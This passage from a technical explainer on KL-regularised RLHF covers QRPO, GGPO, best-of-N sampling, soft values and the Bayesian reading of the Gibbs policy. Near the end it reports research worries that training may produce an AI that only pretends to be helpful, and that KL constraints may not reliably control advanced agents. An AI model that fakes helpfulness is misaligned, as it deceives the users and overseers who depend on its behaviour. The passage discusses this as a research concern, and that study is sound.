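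This difference helps when the policy class is too small. Suppose we train the restricted policy on pairs drawn from the reference policy, with three A–B pairs for every two A–C pairs. REBEL averages the reward gaps, so its fitted parameter is (3 × 1 + 2 × 2)/5 = 1.4, which is the best value in the class. DPO gives 1.33. REBEL's fitted value still depends on the mix of pairs. With nine A–B pairs for every A–C pair, it is 1.1.

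The pairs can come from any source, including an old dataset. Zhang shows that if the reference is the policy that generated the data, the gradient for this kind of regression is the policy gradient with the troublesome probability ratio removed. But training needs at least two responses to the same prompt, which takes substantial resources when each response is a long sequence of agent actions.

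Another drawback of comparing responses only with each other, as Matrenok and colleagues point out, is that the update tends to lower the probability of one response in a pair even when both are better than what the model currently writes. As with DPO, both probabilities can also fall, and the lost probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

### Choosing a reward for which Z is known

With a known Z, one response would be enough. The target for its log ratio would be

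β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z(x),

and training could minimise the squared error. A 2024 method called DRO learns an estimate of the last term alongside the policy. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that no estimate of Z is necessary.

QRPO replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the fraction of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were. The normalising constant is then the same for every prompt:

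Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. The best policy therefore makes responses above the 77th percentile more likely than under the reference policy, and the rest less likely. A response at the top becomes ten times as likely, and one at the median about a fifteenth as likely.

Before training, the method samples some reference responses to each prompt and scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of these scores that its own score matches or exceeds. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With only one, the estimate is always 0 or 1, but its average is still the true quantile, and squared-error training fits the average. Errors in a quantile stay between −1 and 1, whereas errors in an estimate of Z can be very large.

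The formula for Z does not hold when rewards take only a few values. In the running example the quantile rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and at β = 1 the true Z is 2.04, while the formula gives 1.72. Matrenok and colleagues compute Z separately for such cases. A more basic limitation is that QRPO's target policy differs from the original one. QRPO keeps the ranking of the responses but discards the distances between their rewards, so a response slightly better than the rest gets the same boost as one far better.

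They trained 225 models with each method, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
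|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests the code passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 20.9% for the model before training. QRPO was never behind on these measures, but its lead over the best alternative was often small. For all four methods, many of the best models came from runs with a very weak KL penalty. Matrenok and colleagues warn that this setting gives the best scores on narrow tasks but would be unstable in a large training pipeline.

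### Equalising adjusted rewards within a group

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, published in October, extend the comparison of adjusted rewards from pairs to groups. Their method, GGPO, takes m responses to a prompt, which may come from an older policy, and minimises

β log( (1/m) Σ_i exp(R_i/β) ) − (1/m) Σ_i R_i,

where R_i is the adjusted reward of response i. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only when all the adjusted rewards are equal. Its gradient pushes the log-probability of each response up or down in proportion to q_i − 1/m, where q is the softmax of the values R_i/β. Suppose a group contains A, B and C once each, and the policy is still the reference. At β = 1, q is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the step favours C and pushes down A and, more gently, B.

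This loss was chosen for its link to the regularised value. If the responses come from the current policy and the group is very large, the loss equals the policy's shortfall in that value, β KL(π||π*). For the reference policy in the running example, this is 0.327. If the responses come from a different policy, the shortfall is at most the loss times the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any response. That ratio can be huge for long texts, so the guarantee is weak where old data would be most useful. The closest earlier method, AGRO, minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards, which is half the average of REBEL's squared difference over random pairs.

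Zhang and Zhang tested the methods on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, β = 0.01 and groups of eight. They kept only groups with both correct and incorrect answers, since the others carry no information about correctness. After 8,000 updates, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks and three runs was 46.6% with GGPO, 45.1% with AGRO and 42.6% with GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, with one run per method, the averages were 57.0%, 55.8% and 55.5%, respectively.

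GGPO's advantage was larger when the training data was older. In the standard setting, new responses were collected every 8 updates. When they were collected every 128 updates, GGPO still scored 46.4%, while AGRO's score fell by 4.2 points and GRPO's fell to 39.0%. Adding capped probability ratios to GRPO raised its score only to 40.7%.

These results also depend on GGPO making the current policy the new reference every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, its accuracy on the smaller model was only 33.0%, well below GRPO's. The low accuracy came from failing to reach the Gibbs target, not from the target itself, which at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^100 and is therefore almost always correct wherever the reference has any realistic chance of success. Refreshing the reference replaces one distant target with a series of nearer ones. It also changes the overall target,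 because the values of 1/β add up across rounds, so 50 exact rounds at β = 0.01 would amount to β = 0.0002 relative to the original model.

### Resampling responses from the reference policy

Sampling methods leave the model's weights unchanged and do the extra computation each time a user sends a prompt. If the highest possible reward is known, rejection sampling produces exact samples from the Gibbs policy. It draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise tries again. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that the average number of draws grows with the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the running example at β = 1, this ratio is 0.529/0.2, so the method needs 2.65 draws on average. If the Gibbs policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces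 once in a billion draws, the method needs at least 500 million draws on average.

Soft best-of-N instead samples a fixed number N of responses from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Z is unnecessary because the probabilities only have to add up to one over the N candidates. As β falls to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, which picks the candidate with the highest reward.

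With two draws in the running example, C is certain to win if both draws are C (probability 0.04). It beats A with probability 0.88 (a pair that comes up 20% of the time) and B with probability 0.73 (12%). C's overall probability of winning is therefore 0.304. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C at β = 1.

| N | Soft best-of-N | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
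| 2 | 0.355, 0.342, 0.304 | 0.250, 0.390, 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.262, 0.338, 0.401 | 0.063, 0.347, 0.590 |
| 100 | 0.182, 0.294, 0.524 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |
| Limit | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0, 0, 1 |

As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the Gibbs policy, while best-of-N approaches a policy that always gives C. The number of draws is therefore the only control over how far best-of-N moves from the reference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound of log N − 1 + 1/N on its divergence from the reference. At N = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the actual divergence in the example is 0.56. The Gibbs policy with the same expected reward, 1.53, has β = 0.75 and a divergence of 0.53, so best-of-4 diverges only slightly more than necessary. The gap can be wider with other rewards. In a three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*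 (2025), best-of-N stays well short of the best trade-off until N is about 50.

That paper, by Verdun and colleagues, also bounds the error of soft best-of-N. If π_N is the distribution of the chosen response, then

KL(π*||π_N) ≤ log(1 + v/N),

where v is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by Z². In the running example v is 0.75. For N = 4 the bound is 0.171 and the true divergence is 0.037. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, where sinh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/2. This equals 0.27/N at β = 1 but about 5,500/N at β = 0.1, so a weak KL penalty can require thousands of draws before the guarantee means anything.

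In the running example, the divergence falls from 0.037 at N = 4 to about 0.00005 at N = 100, a factor of more than 700 for a 25-fold increase in N. This contradicts the argument by Verdun and colleagues that the rate of 1/N cannot be improved. The average of the N weights differs from Z by a random error of order 1/√N, but these errors are as likely to be positive as negative and largely cancel when we average over many draws. Each response's probability is then off by an amount of order 1/N, and the KL divergence, which depends on the square of small differences, is of order 1/N². Their upper bound remains valid, but for a fixed prompt with bounded rewards it becomes very loose as N grows.

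A developer may care more about how far soft best-of-N drifts from the reference policy. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds that of the Gibbs policy, for any N and even for unbounded rewards. At N = 4 in the example, the divergence is 0.149, against 0.323 for the Gibbs policy. An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues, which uses only the range of the rewards, gives 1.05. Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that can be estimated from samples, namely log N minus the entropy of the N selection probabilities, averaged over many sets of draws. This bound exceeds the Gibbs policy's divergence by less than log 2. Low drift is not evidence that soft best-of-N approximates the Gibbs policy well, since at N = 1 the output is a sample from the reference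 policy and has no drift.

### Soft values and next-token probabilities

Resampling wastes most of its work on complete responses that it then discards. Guiding the model at each token could avoid this. The guidance comes from V(s), which researchers call the soft value of a partial response s. With Z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference policy might finish s, the next-token formula from the earlier section becomes

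π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) Z(sa)/Z(s).

The next-token formula follows from the formula for whole responses. Summing the whole-response formula over all responses that begin with s shows that a response from the Gibbs policy begins with s with probability π_ref(s) Z(s)/Z(x), where π_ref(s) is the same probability under the reference policy. Dividing the Gibbs probability for s followed by the token a by the Gibbs probability for s gives the next-token formula.

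With exact soft values, rejection sampling can work on one token at a time. Suppose each token of a 100-token response is up to twice as likely under the Gibbs policy as under the reference. Rejecting whole responses could take 2^100 draws, but rejecting individual tokens takes about two draws per position. But each Z(s) is a sum over all possible continuations, so this method still requires computing a normalising constant at every step.

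One can instead train a network to predict the soft values. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

Z(s) = 1 + p(s)(e^(1/β) − 1),

where p(s) is the probability that the reference policy will finish correctly. At β = 0.1, a token that raises this probability from 1% to 2% becomes almost twice as likely relative to its alternatives. Measuring such a difference directly is expensive, since even 1,000 completions estimate a 1% probability with a standard error of about 30% of its size. The network has to generalise from far fewer completions of each partial response.

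*Q♯* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to predict the whole distribution of the final reward when the reference policy finishes the response. The soft value follows from that distribution. Because the reference policy stays fixed, the training targets do not move, unlike in methods that fit a value to their own predictions at the next step. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) learn from preferences instead of rewards. They compare sampled completions with the one the reference policy produces by always choosing the most likely token. Their practical version derives the value from a prediction of the average preference. This is an approximation, because the exact soft value averages exponentials.

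Small errors in the values can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens, a, b and c, which the reference policy produces equally often. The target rules out any response containing c, so a correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the estimate of Z(s) is 10% too high whenever the last token is a, the sampler chooses a with probability 52.4%. Over 100 tokens this adds about 2.4 to the expected number of a's, half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 tokens it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the sampler's responses barely overlap with the intended ones.

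An estimate can also be accurate but one token late. If the predicted value reflects every token except the newest, it is the same for every choice of next token, so the sampler reproduces the reference policy. The value reflects the choice only after the token has been added. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler go back. Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial responses, sometimes adding a token and sometimes deleting the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. If the rewards of complete responses are known, the walk eventually visits complete responses in proportion to their Gibbs probabilities, even when the values along the way are wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of errors, VGB's accuracy does not get worse with length. VGB takes extra steps for each response, but it outperformed simpler samplers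 on several measures in generating balanced brackets and Python test cases.

Errors do not build up in this way when the estimated values are consistent, meaning that they are the exact soft values for some reward, even the wrong one. Separate predictions for each partial response do not guarantee this consistency. A trained policy guarantees it because the ratio π_θ(s)/π_ref(s) always equals its average over the reference policy's continuations of s.

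## The Gibbs policy as a Bayesian posterior over responses

Bayes' rule has the same shape as the Gibbs formula. It starts from a prior, which is a set of probabilities held before seeing some evidence, and returns a posterior, the probabilities to hold afterwards:

posterior(y) = prior(y) × likelihood(y) / evidence.

The likelihood of y is the probability of the observation if y is true, and the denominator, called the evidence, is the overall probability of the observation. The Gibbs policy fits this pattern with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and Z as the evidence. However, exp(r/β) is awkward to interpret as a likelihood because it can exceed 1 and it isn't obvious what observation it refers to.

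### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, supplies an observation. The tutorial covers an approach called control as inference, which adds a yes-or-no variable O for whether a piece of behaviour is "optimal" and defines the probability of "yes" as an exponential of the reward. For a single response and a KL coefficient β, the definition is

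P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them meets this condition and leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. In the running example, the rewards of A, B and C become −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Response | Prior | Probability of O = 1 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
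| A | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.529 |

The posterior is the Gibbs policy. The products add up to 0.378, which is the probability that a response from the reference policy counts as optimal. It is also the share of draws that rejection sampling accepts.

The word "optimal" is used loosely here, since A is the worst response and still has a 13.5% probability of being optimal. Subtracting 3 from the original rewards instead of 2 would lower C's probability of being optimal to 0.368 and the evidence to 0.139, but the posterior would stay the same because it depends only on the ratios between the likelihoods. Levine also describes a version without O, in which exp(r/β) is just a non-negative weight. That version allows rewards without a maximum, as long as Z is finite.

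### The regularised value as a lower bound

For any policy π that gives every response some probability, the log of the evidence satisfies

log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]
≥ Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]
= E_π r/β − KL(π||π_ref).

The inequality holds because the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). The last line is the regularised value divided by β. Statisticians call this quantity the evidence lower bound. Maximising it over π is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

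The gap between the bound and the log evidence is KL(π||π*), which is the shortfall divided by β. In the example, the log evidence is log 0.378 = −0.973. The reference policy has an average shifted reward of −1.3 and zero divergence from itself, so its bound is −1.3. The gap is 0.327, which matches the shortfall calculated earlier.

### When the environment responds at random

The best policy and the exact posterior can differ when the outcome depends on chance as well as on the model's choices. Suppose a model can answer from memory, for a reward of 1, or run a web search. The search has a 50% chance of finding a good page. The reward is 2 if it does and −2 if it doesn't, so the average reward for searching is 0. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 1.

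Bayes' rule weights the memory option by e, or 2.72, and the search by the average of e² and e^(−2), or 3.76. The posterior therefore favours the search, with probability 0.58. It also raises the probability that a search finds a good page from 0.5 to 0.98, because a search that turned out well most likely found a good page. But a policy cannot control the search engine. Levine warns that an agent following such a posterior takes extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

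To solve this, Levine keeps the environment's probabilities fixed in the lower bound and lets only the policy vary. The weights then depend on average rewards, e¹ for memory and e⁰ for the search, and the probability of searching falls to 0.27. This policy has the highest regularised value, but it only approximates the posterior. The two are the same when a model only writes text, because the next partial response is always the current one plus the chosen token.

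### Korbak, Perez and Buckley's argument

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this correspondence explains why the KL penalty works. They first note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several responses if there is a tie. They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of repetitive and less fluent text in tasks ranging from translation to code generation.

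Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent the collapse, because the optimum itself is collapsed. They argue that nobody wants a language model that produces only one response, even if that response is the best. They give two reasons to keep a full distribution even for a task such as translation, where they concede that a single best output may seem enough. The spread of the probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, and the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw on many samples can do better.

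Adding the KL penalty changes the goal from finding the highest reward to updating a prior. The target is π_ref reweighted towards responses with higher reward, and training is variational inference towards that target. On this account, that is why the trained model keeps the fluency and variety of the reference model.

The Bayesian view also splits the work into modelling, where a developer chooses a target distribution, and inference, where the developer finds a way to sample from it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. To stop a model from ever cursing, a developer can multiply π_ref by 1 for responses without curse words and by 0 for the rest. If A contained a curse, the target would give B and C probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same ratio as under the reference policy, and there would be no β to set. To sample from the target, the developer can train a policy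 or use a method such as rejection sampling.

The split is useful even if one rejects the rest of the argument, because it separates a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one, as with GGPO and a fixed reference policy. A developer can also sample from a proposed target on a small scale and inspect the results before paying for any training.

### Does minimising a divergence explain the method's success?

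Korbak and colleagues' boldest claim is that KL-regularised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence from a target, and that reward maximisation has little to do with it. As evidence, they observe that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, and that generative distributional control (GDC), which reduces the forward KL and is not a form of reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

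The claim cannot be tested on the regularised objective itself. By the shortfall formula, any change that raises the regularised value lowers the divergence from π* by a proportional amount, so no experiment could separate the two effects.

Minimising a divergence also doesn't guarantee variety. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy in the running example gives C a probability of 0.9999, so a method that perfectly minimises the divergence from it will collapse. The target itself must have variety, and a suitable reward can specify almost any target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, positive for responses that the reference policy underproduces and negative for those it overproduces. If p is the desired distribution and the reference policy can produce everything p can, the reward β log(p/π_ref) makes p the Gibbs policy. At β = 1, rewards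 of −0.41, 0.11 and 0.51 for A, B and C would give all three a probability of 1/3.

GDC's results do support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning is not the only way to reach such a target. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

Later work has weakened the other observation, that training degenerates without the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the GLM-5 recipe drops the penalty to speed up learning, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

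Two facts help reconcile these recipes with the collapse argument. First, many of them reward correct answers, and a problem usually has a vast number of correct responses that tie for the highest reward. Any distribution over those responses is optimal, including a varied one. Second, training stays fairly close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty. Lambert cites research showing that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find ones with a low KL divergence from the original model.

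In *All of Tomek Korbak's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Korbak suggests that early stopping and the clipping in PPO act as implicit KL penalties, so methods that use them still update a prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, cites supporting evidence from Leo Gao and colleagues, who found that at the same divergence, an explicit penalty achieved more reward from the reward model than early stopping did, but no more of the true reward. This finding is a reason to limit how far the policy moves, but not evidence that the policy has to be a posterior. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the exact posterior result holds for implicit penalties.

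They also point out that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one kind of high-reward response. An exact posterior wouldn't do this. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under π_ref, so a model that has dropped one of them has not reached the Gibbs policy.

### What the KL penalty is for

In an online discussion prompted by the paper, participants gave quite different reasons for having a KL penalty. Robert Kirk thought the penalty was there to make optimisation work, and that variety, if it matters, belongs in the objective. Another participant argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best, with no randomness. This participant suggested that a developer who wants ten different answers could reward each answer for being unlike the previous ones, which would be more direct than keeping the model close to web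 text. They thought the penalty was useful mainly because it kept the model exploring and stopped the policy from changing faster than the reward model could keep up.

Korbak replied that the original distribution might be valuable in itself because it contains human knowledge, reasoning and norms. If that distribution is already close to what people want, the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text. Korbak added that a good Bayesian wouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Korbak thought the disagreement depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, and accepted that a decision-maker may be right to settle on the best action.

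A third view was that the penalty lets feedback select part of what a predictive model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues, who develop this idea, would like a trained model to behave like the pretrained model conditioned on some fact about the text, such as "the following text is helpful", because they think a predictor would be easier to reason about than an agent with goals. An exact posterior would behave this way.

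They worry that nobody can be sure which fact the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The Gibbs formula doesn't settle which one the model has learned, because it describes the probabilities of responses to prompts for which the reward is known, and two explanations that agree on every training prompt can still disagree on new ones. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, they conclude that a KL constraint to a Bayesian predictor is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent.

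The choice of reference policy depends on which of these purposes it serves. Developers who want the reward model to stay accurate as the policy changes can replace the reference whenever they collect new comparisons. If they want to condition the pretrained model, they have to keep the reference fixed, because each replacement ties the policy less closely to that model.

### What the likelihood refers to

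In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the likelihood is the probability of observed data. Here, the developer assumes O = 1 without observing it, and defines its probability so that the posterior is the Gibbs policy. The human comparisons are observed data, but they are evidence about the reward function, so conditioning on them gives a posterior over reward functions rather than over responses.

For some rewards, the Gibbs policy conditions on a real event. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, by asking people how likely a response is to have some property and taking the log of their estimate. Suppose people judge that A, B and C are accurate with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy gives them probabilities 0.233, 0.349 and 0.419, which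 are the probabilities that a response drawn from the reference policy is A, B or C, given that it is accurate.

The same example shows the effect of choosing β by hand. At β = 0.5, each likelihood is squared, as if two independent checks had both found the response accurate, and C's probability rises to 0.630. At β = 0.1, it is as if ten checks had agreed, and C's probability is 0.996. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues compared weak penalties to updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example, which corresponds to β = 0.02. Fifty copies of one judgement contain no more information than the judgement itself, so by Bayesian standards a low β overstates the evidence. With a true likelihood, β would have to be 1. Korbak and colleagues accept that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

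Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure can be read similarly. They multiply the odds of success by e^(1/β), as if an unreliable witness had reported a success. If 1% of the reference policy's responses succeed, the Gibbs policy succeeds 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. The Gibbs policy becomes the reference policy conditioned on success only as β approaches zero.

Under a Bradley–Terry reward model, the probability that a labeller prefers y to a fixed response with reward r₀ is σ(r(y) − r₀). When r₀ is far above every other reward, this probability is almost exactly proportional to exp(r(y)). So at β = 1, the Gibbs policy is very nearly the posterior over responses given that a labeller preferred the response to an extremely good one. With r₀ = 6 in the running example, the posterior is 0.181, 0.293 and 0.526, and the Gibbs policy is 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.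 Labellers don't make this comparison in practice, but it gives exp(r) a meaning that follows from the preference model.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain a pattern that Yuntao Bai and colleagues found experimentally in 2022. Throughout RLHF training, expected reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

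Part of the explanation follows from the rates of change given earlier. As 1/β increases, expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, and the divergence rises at 1/β times that variance. If the variance stays near its initial value v, the gain in expected reward is v/β and the divergence is v/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in expected reward = √(2v · KL).

In the running example v is 0.61, and the formula works well until the expected reward gets close to its maximum of 2.

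| β | Actual gain | √(2v · KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

If the rewards of reference responses follow a normal distribution, the variance is the same at every β and the square-root formula is exact. But the formula describes optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training, which need not be optimal for any β. The square-root pattern is also weak evidence for the Bayesian view, because many training methods should produce it. Near the reference policy, almost any smooth change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence in proportion to its square.

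### Generalised Bayes

One response to the missing likelihood is to use an update that does not need one. In 2016 the statisticians Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a general framework for updating beliefs using a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis does. The update multiplies the prior by exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive weight, and renormalises. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the negative reward and w = 1/β, the result is the Gibbs policy, which is why Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

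We can still justify the exponential by requiring that updating on two rewards in turn gives the same result as updating once on their sum. If each update multiplies the prior by a function g of the reward, then g(r₁ + r₂) must equal g(r₁)g(r₂), up to a constant that cancels in normalisation. The only smooth functions with this property are exponentials. The requirement does not fix the rate of the exponential, so generalised Bayes needs no likelihood but still requires a choice of β.

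The Gibbs policy also differs from the usual Gibbs posterior in statistics, where the hypotheses are possible values of an unknown quantity. The loss in that posterior adds up over observations, so the posterior narrows as data accumulate. The Gibbs policy doesn't narrow in this way. Two reward models that give the same scores lead to the same policy at the same β, even if one learned them from a thousand comparisons and the other from a million. In the running example, the rewards are known exactly, but the policy gives C a probability of only 0.529. The remaining 0.471 is due to the penalty, not to doubt about which response is best.

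This matters when a learner has to discover the rewards by trying actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that a popular approximation based on control as inference can do badly even on very basic problems of this kind. A small modification gives algorithms with proven guarantees. The paper connects these algorithms to Thompson sampling, which chooses actions according to the learner's uncertainty about their rewards.

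### When the policy is an exact posterior

In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) asks what must be true for a KL-regularised policy to be literally a posterior. The paper starts from a single joint distribution P over a prompt x, a response y and a signal z. The reference policy is P(y|x), and the optimal policy must equal P(y|x,z), the distribution of responses given the prompt and the signal. Ortega and Braun had earlier derived the regularised objective from the resources that deliberation uses.

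For a single response with no later steps, taking logs of the Gibbs formula then gives

r(x,y) − β log Z(x) = β log( P(y|x,z) / P(y|x) ).

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the signal, which measures how much more likely one becomes on learning the other. The left-hand side is the implicit reward. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals P(z|x,y)/P(z|x), so

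r(x,y) = β log P(z|x,y) + a constant for each prompt.

In an exact posterior, the reward can only measure how strongly the signal supports a response. A developer who wants to reward something else, such as brevity, has to find a signal whose probability depends on that quality in the way the intended reward requires. As Ortega notes, the policy still does not determine the baseline of each prompt's rewards.

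With only one signal, the condition is easy to meet because the optimality variable provides a suitable z for any reward with a maximum. The condition becomes restrictive when the developer assigns a reward to every possible signal, because the resulting policies, averaged over the signals, must equal the reference policy. Suppose a user can give only a thumbs-up, with probability 0.378, or a thumbs-down. If the policy after a thumbs-up gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the policy after a thumbs-down must give them probabilities of 0.695, 0.305 and 0. Rewards that meet the condition cannot make C more likely than under the reference policy after both signals, although a developer could easily train two policies that do.

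Ortega's second condition is that the value of knowing certain facts must not depend on the order in which the agent learned them. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so learning a signal changes the probability of a response by the same factor as learning the response changes the probability of the signal. For example, learning that a response is optimal raises C's probability from 0.2 to 0.529, a factor of 2.65, and learning that the response is C raises the probability of "optimal" by the same factor, from 0.378 to 1. Once a designer has chosen the rewards for updating responses on signals, the condition determines the rewards for updating signals on responses, apart from the baselines.

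Ordinary RLHF doesn't impose either condition. Developers fit the reward to comparisons, set β by trial and error, and never specify a joint distribution that contains a signal. Ortega calls updates outside the exact case "posterior-like".

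## Uncertainty about the reward itself

The posterior in the previous section is a distribution over responses for a given reward. Applying Bayes' rule to the human comparisons instead gives a distribution over reward functions. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, this distribution shrinks to a single reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, but the Gibbs policy for that function still spreads probability across responses.

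### The posterior over reward functions

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·ψ(x,y), and let d_i be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the posterior over the weights is

p(θ | comparisons) ∝ p₀(θ) Π_i σ(θ·d_i),

where p₀ is the prior. Each factor σ(θ·d_i) is the probability of a choice that a labeller actually made.

The product has no convenient closed form, but a normal distribution often approximates it well. Take a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights θ̂ and matches the curvature of the log posterior there. The covariance matrix V then satisfies

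V⁻¹ = λI + Σ_i σ(θ̂·d_i) σ(−θ̂·d_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

The reward gap between two responses whose features differ by d has mean θ̂·d and variance dᵀVd. Comparison i adds a multiple of d_i d_iᵀ to V⁻¹, and this multiple is larger when the outcome is harder to predict. It is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.105 for a reward gap of 2.

In the running example, one feature records whether a response answers the question and the other whether it cites a source. Suppose λ = 1 and 88 of 100 labellers prefer C to A. The reward gap between C and A then has mean 1.91 and variance 0.08, while the gap between B and A has mean 0.95 and variance 0.52. The second variance is larger because C has both features and A has neither, so these comparisons don't separate the value of answering the question from the value of citing a source.

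The approximation is poor when data are scarce. If nine of ten labellers prefer C to A and the prior is flat, the approximation gives the gap a mean of 2.20 and a variance of 1.11. The exact values are 2.72 and 1.76, because the true posterior has a long tail towards large gaps. If 88 of 100 labellers prefer C, the approximate variance of 0.095 is close to the exact 0.098.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) train a neural reward model as usual, then apply the same approximation to a small set of added weights. The gradient of the reward with respect to those weights replaces the features. The variance should be larger for responses unlike the training data.

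### Four ways to turn uncertain rewards into a policy

Suppose the rewards of A and B are known to be 0 and 1, while C's reward is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. Ten comparisons leave roughly this much uncertainty. The table shows the results of four rules.

| Rule | Reward used for C at β = 1 | A, B, C at β = 1 | C at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.9999 |
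| Optimistic | 2.5 | 0.133, 0.217, 0.649 | 1.0000 |
| Pessimistic | 1.5 | 0.226, 0.369, 0.405 | 0.0000 |
| Thompson sampling, averaged over draws | a random draw | 0.181, 0.295, 0.524 | 0.83 |

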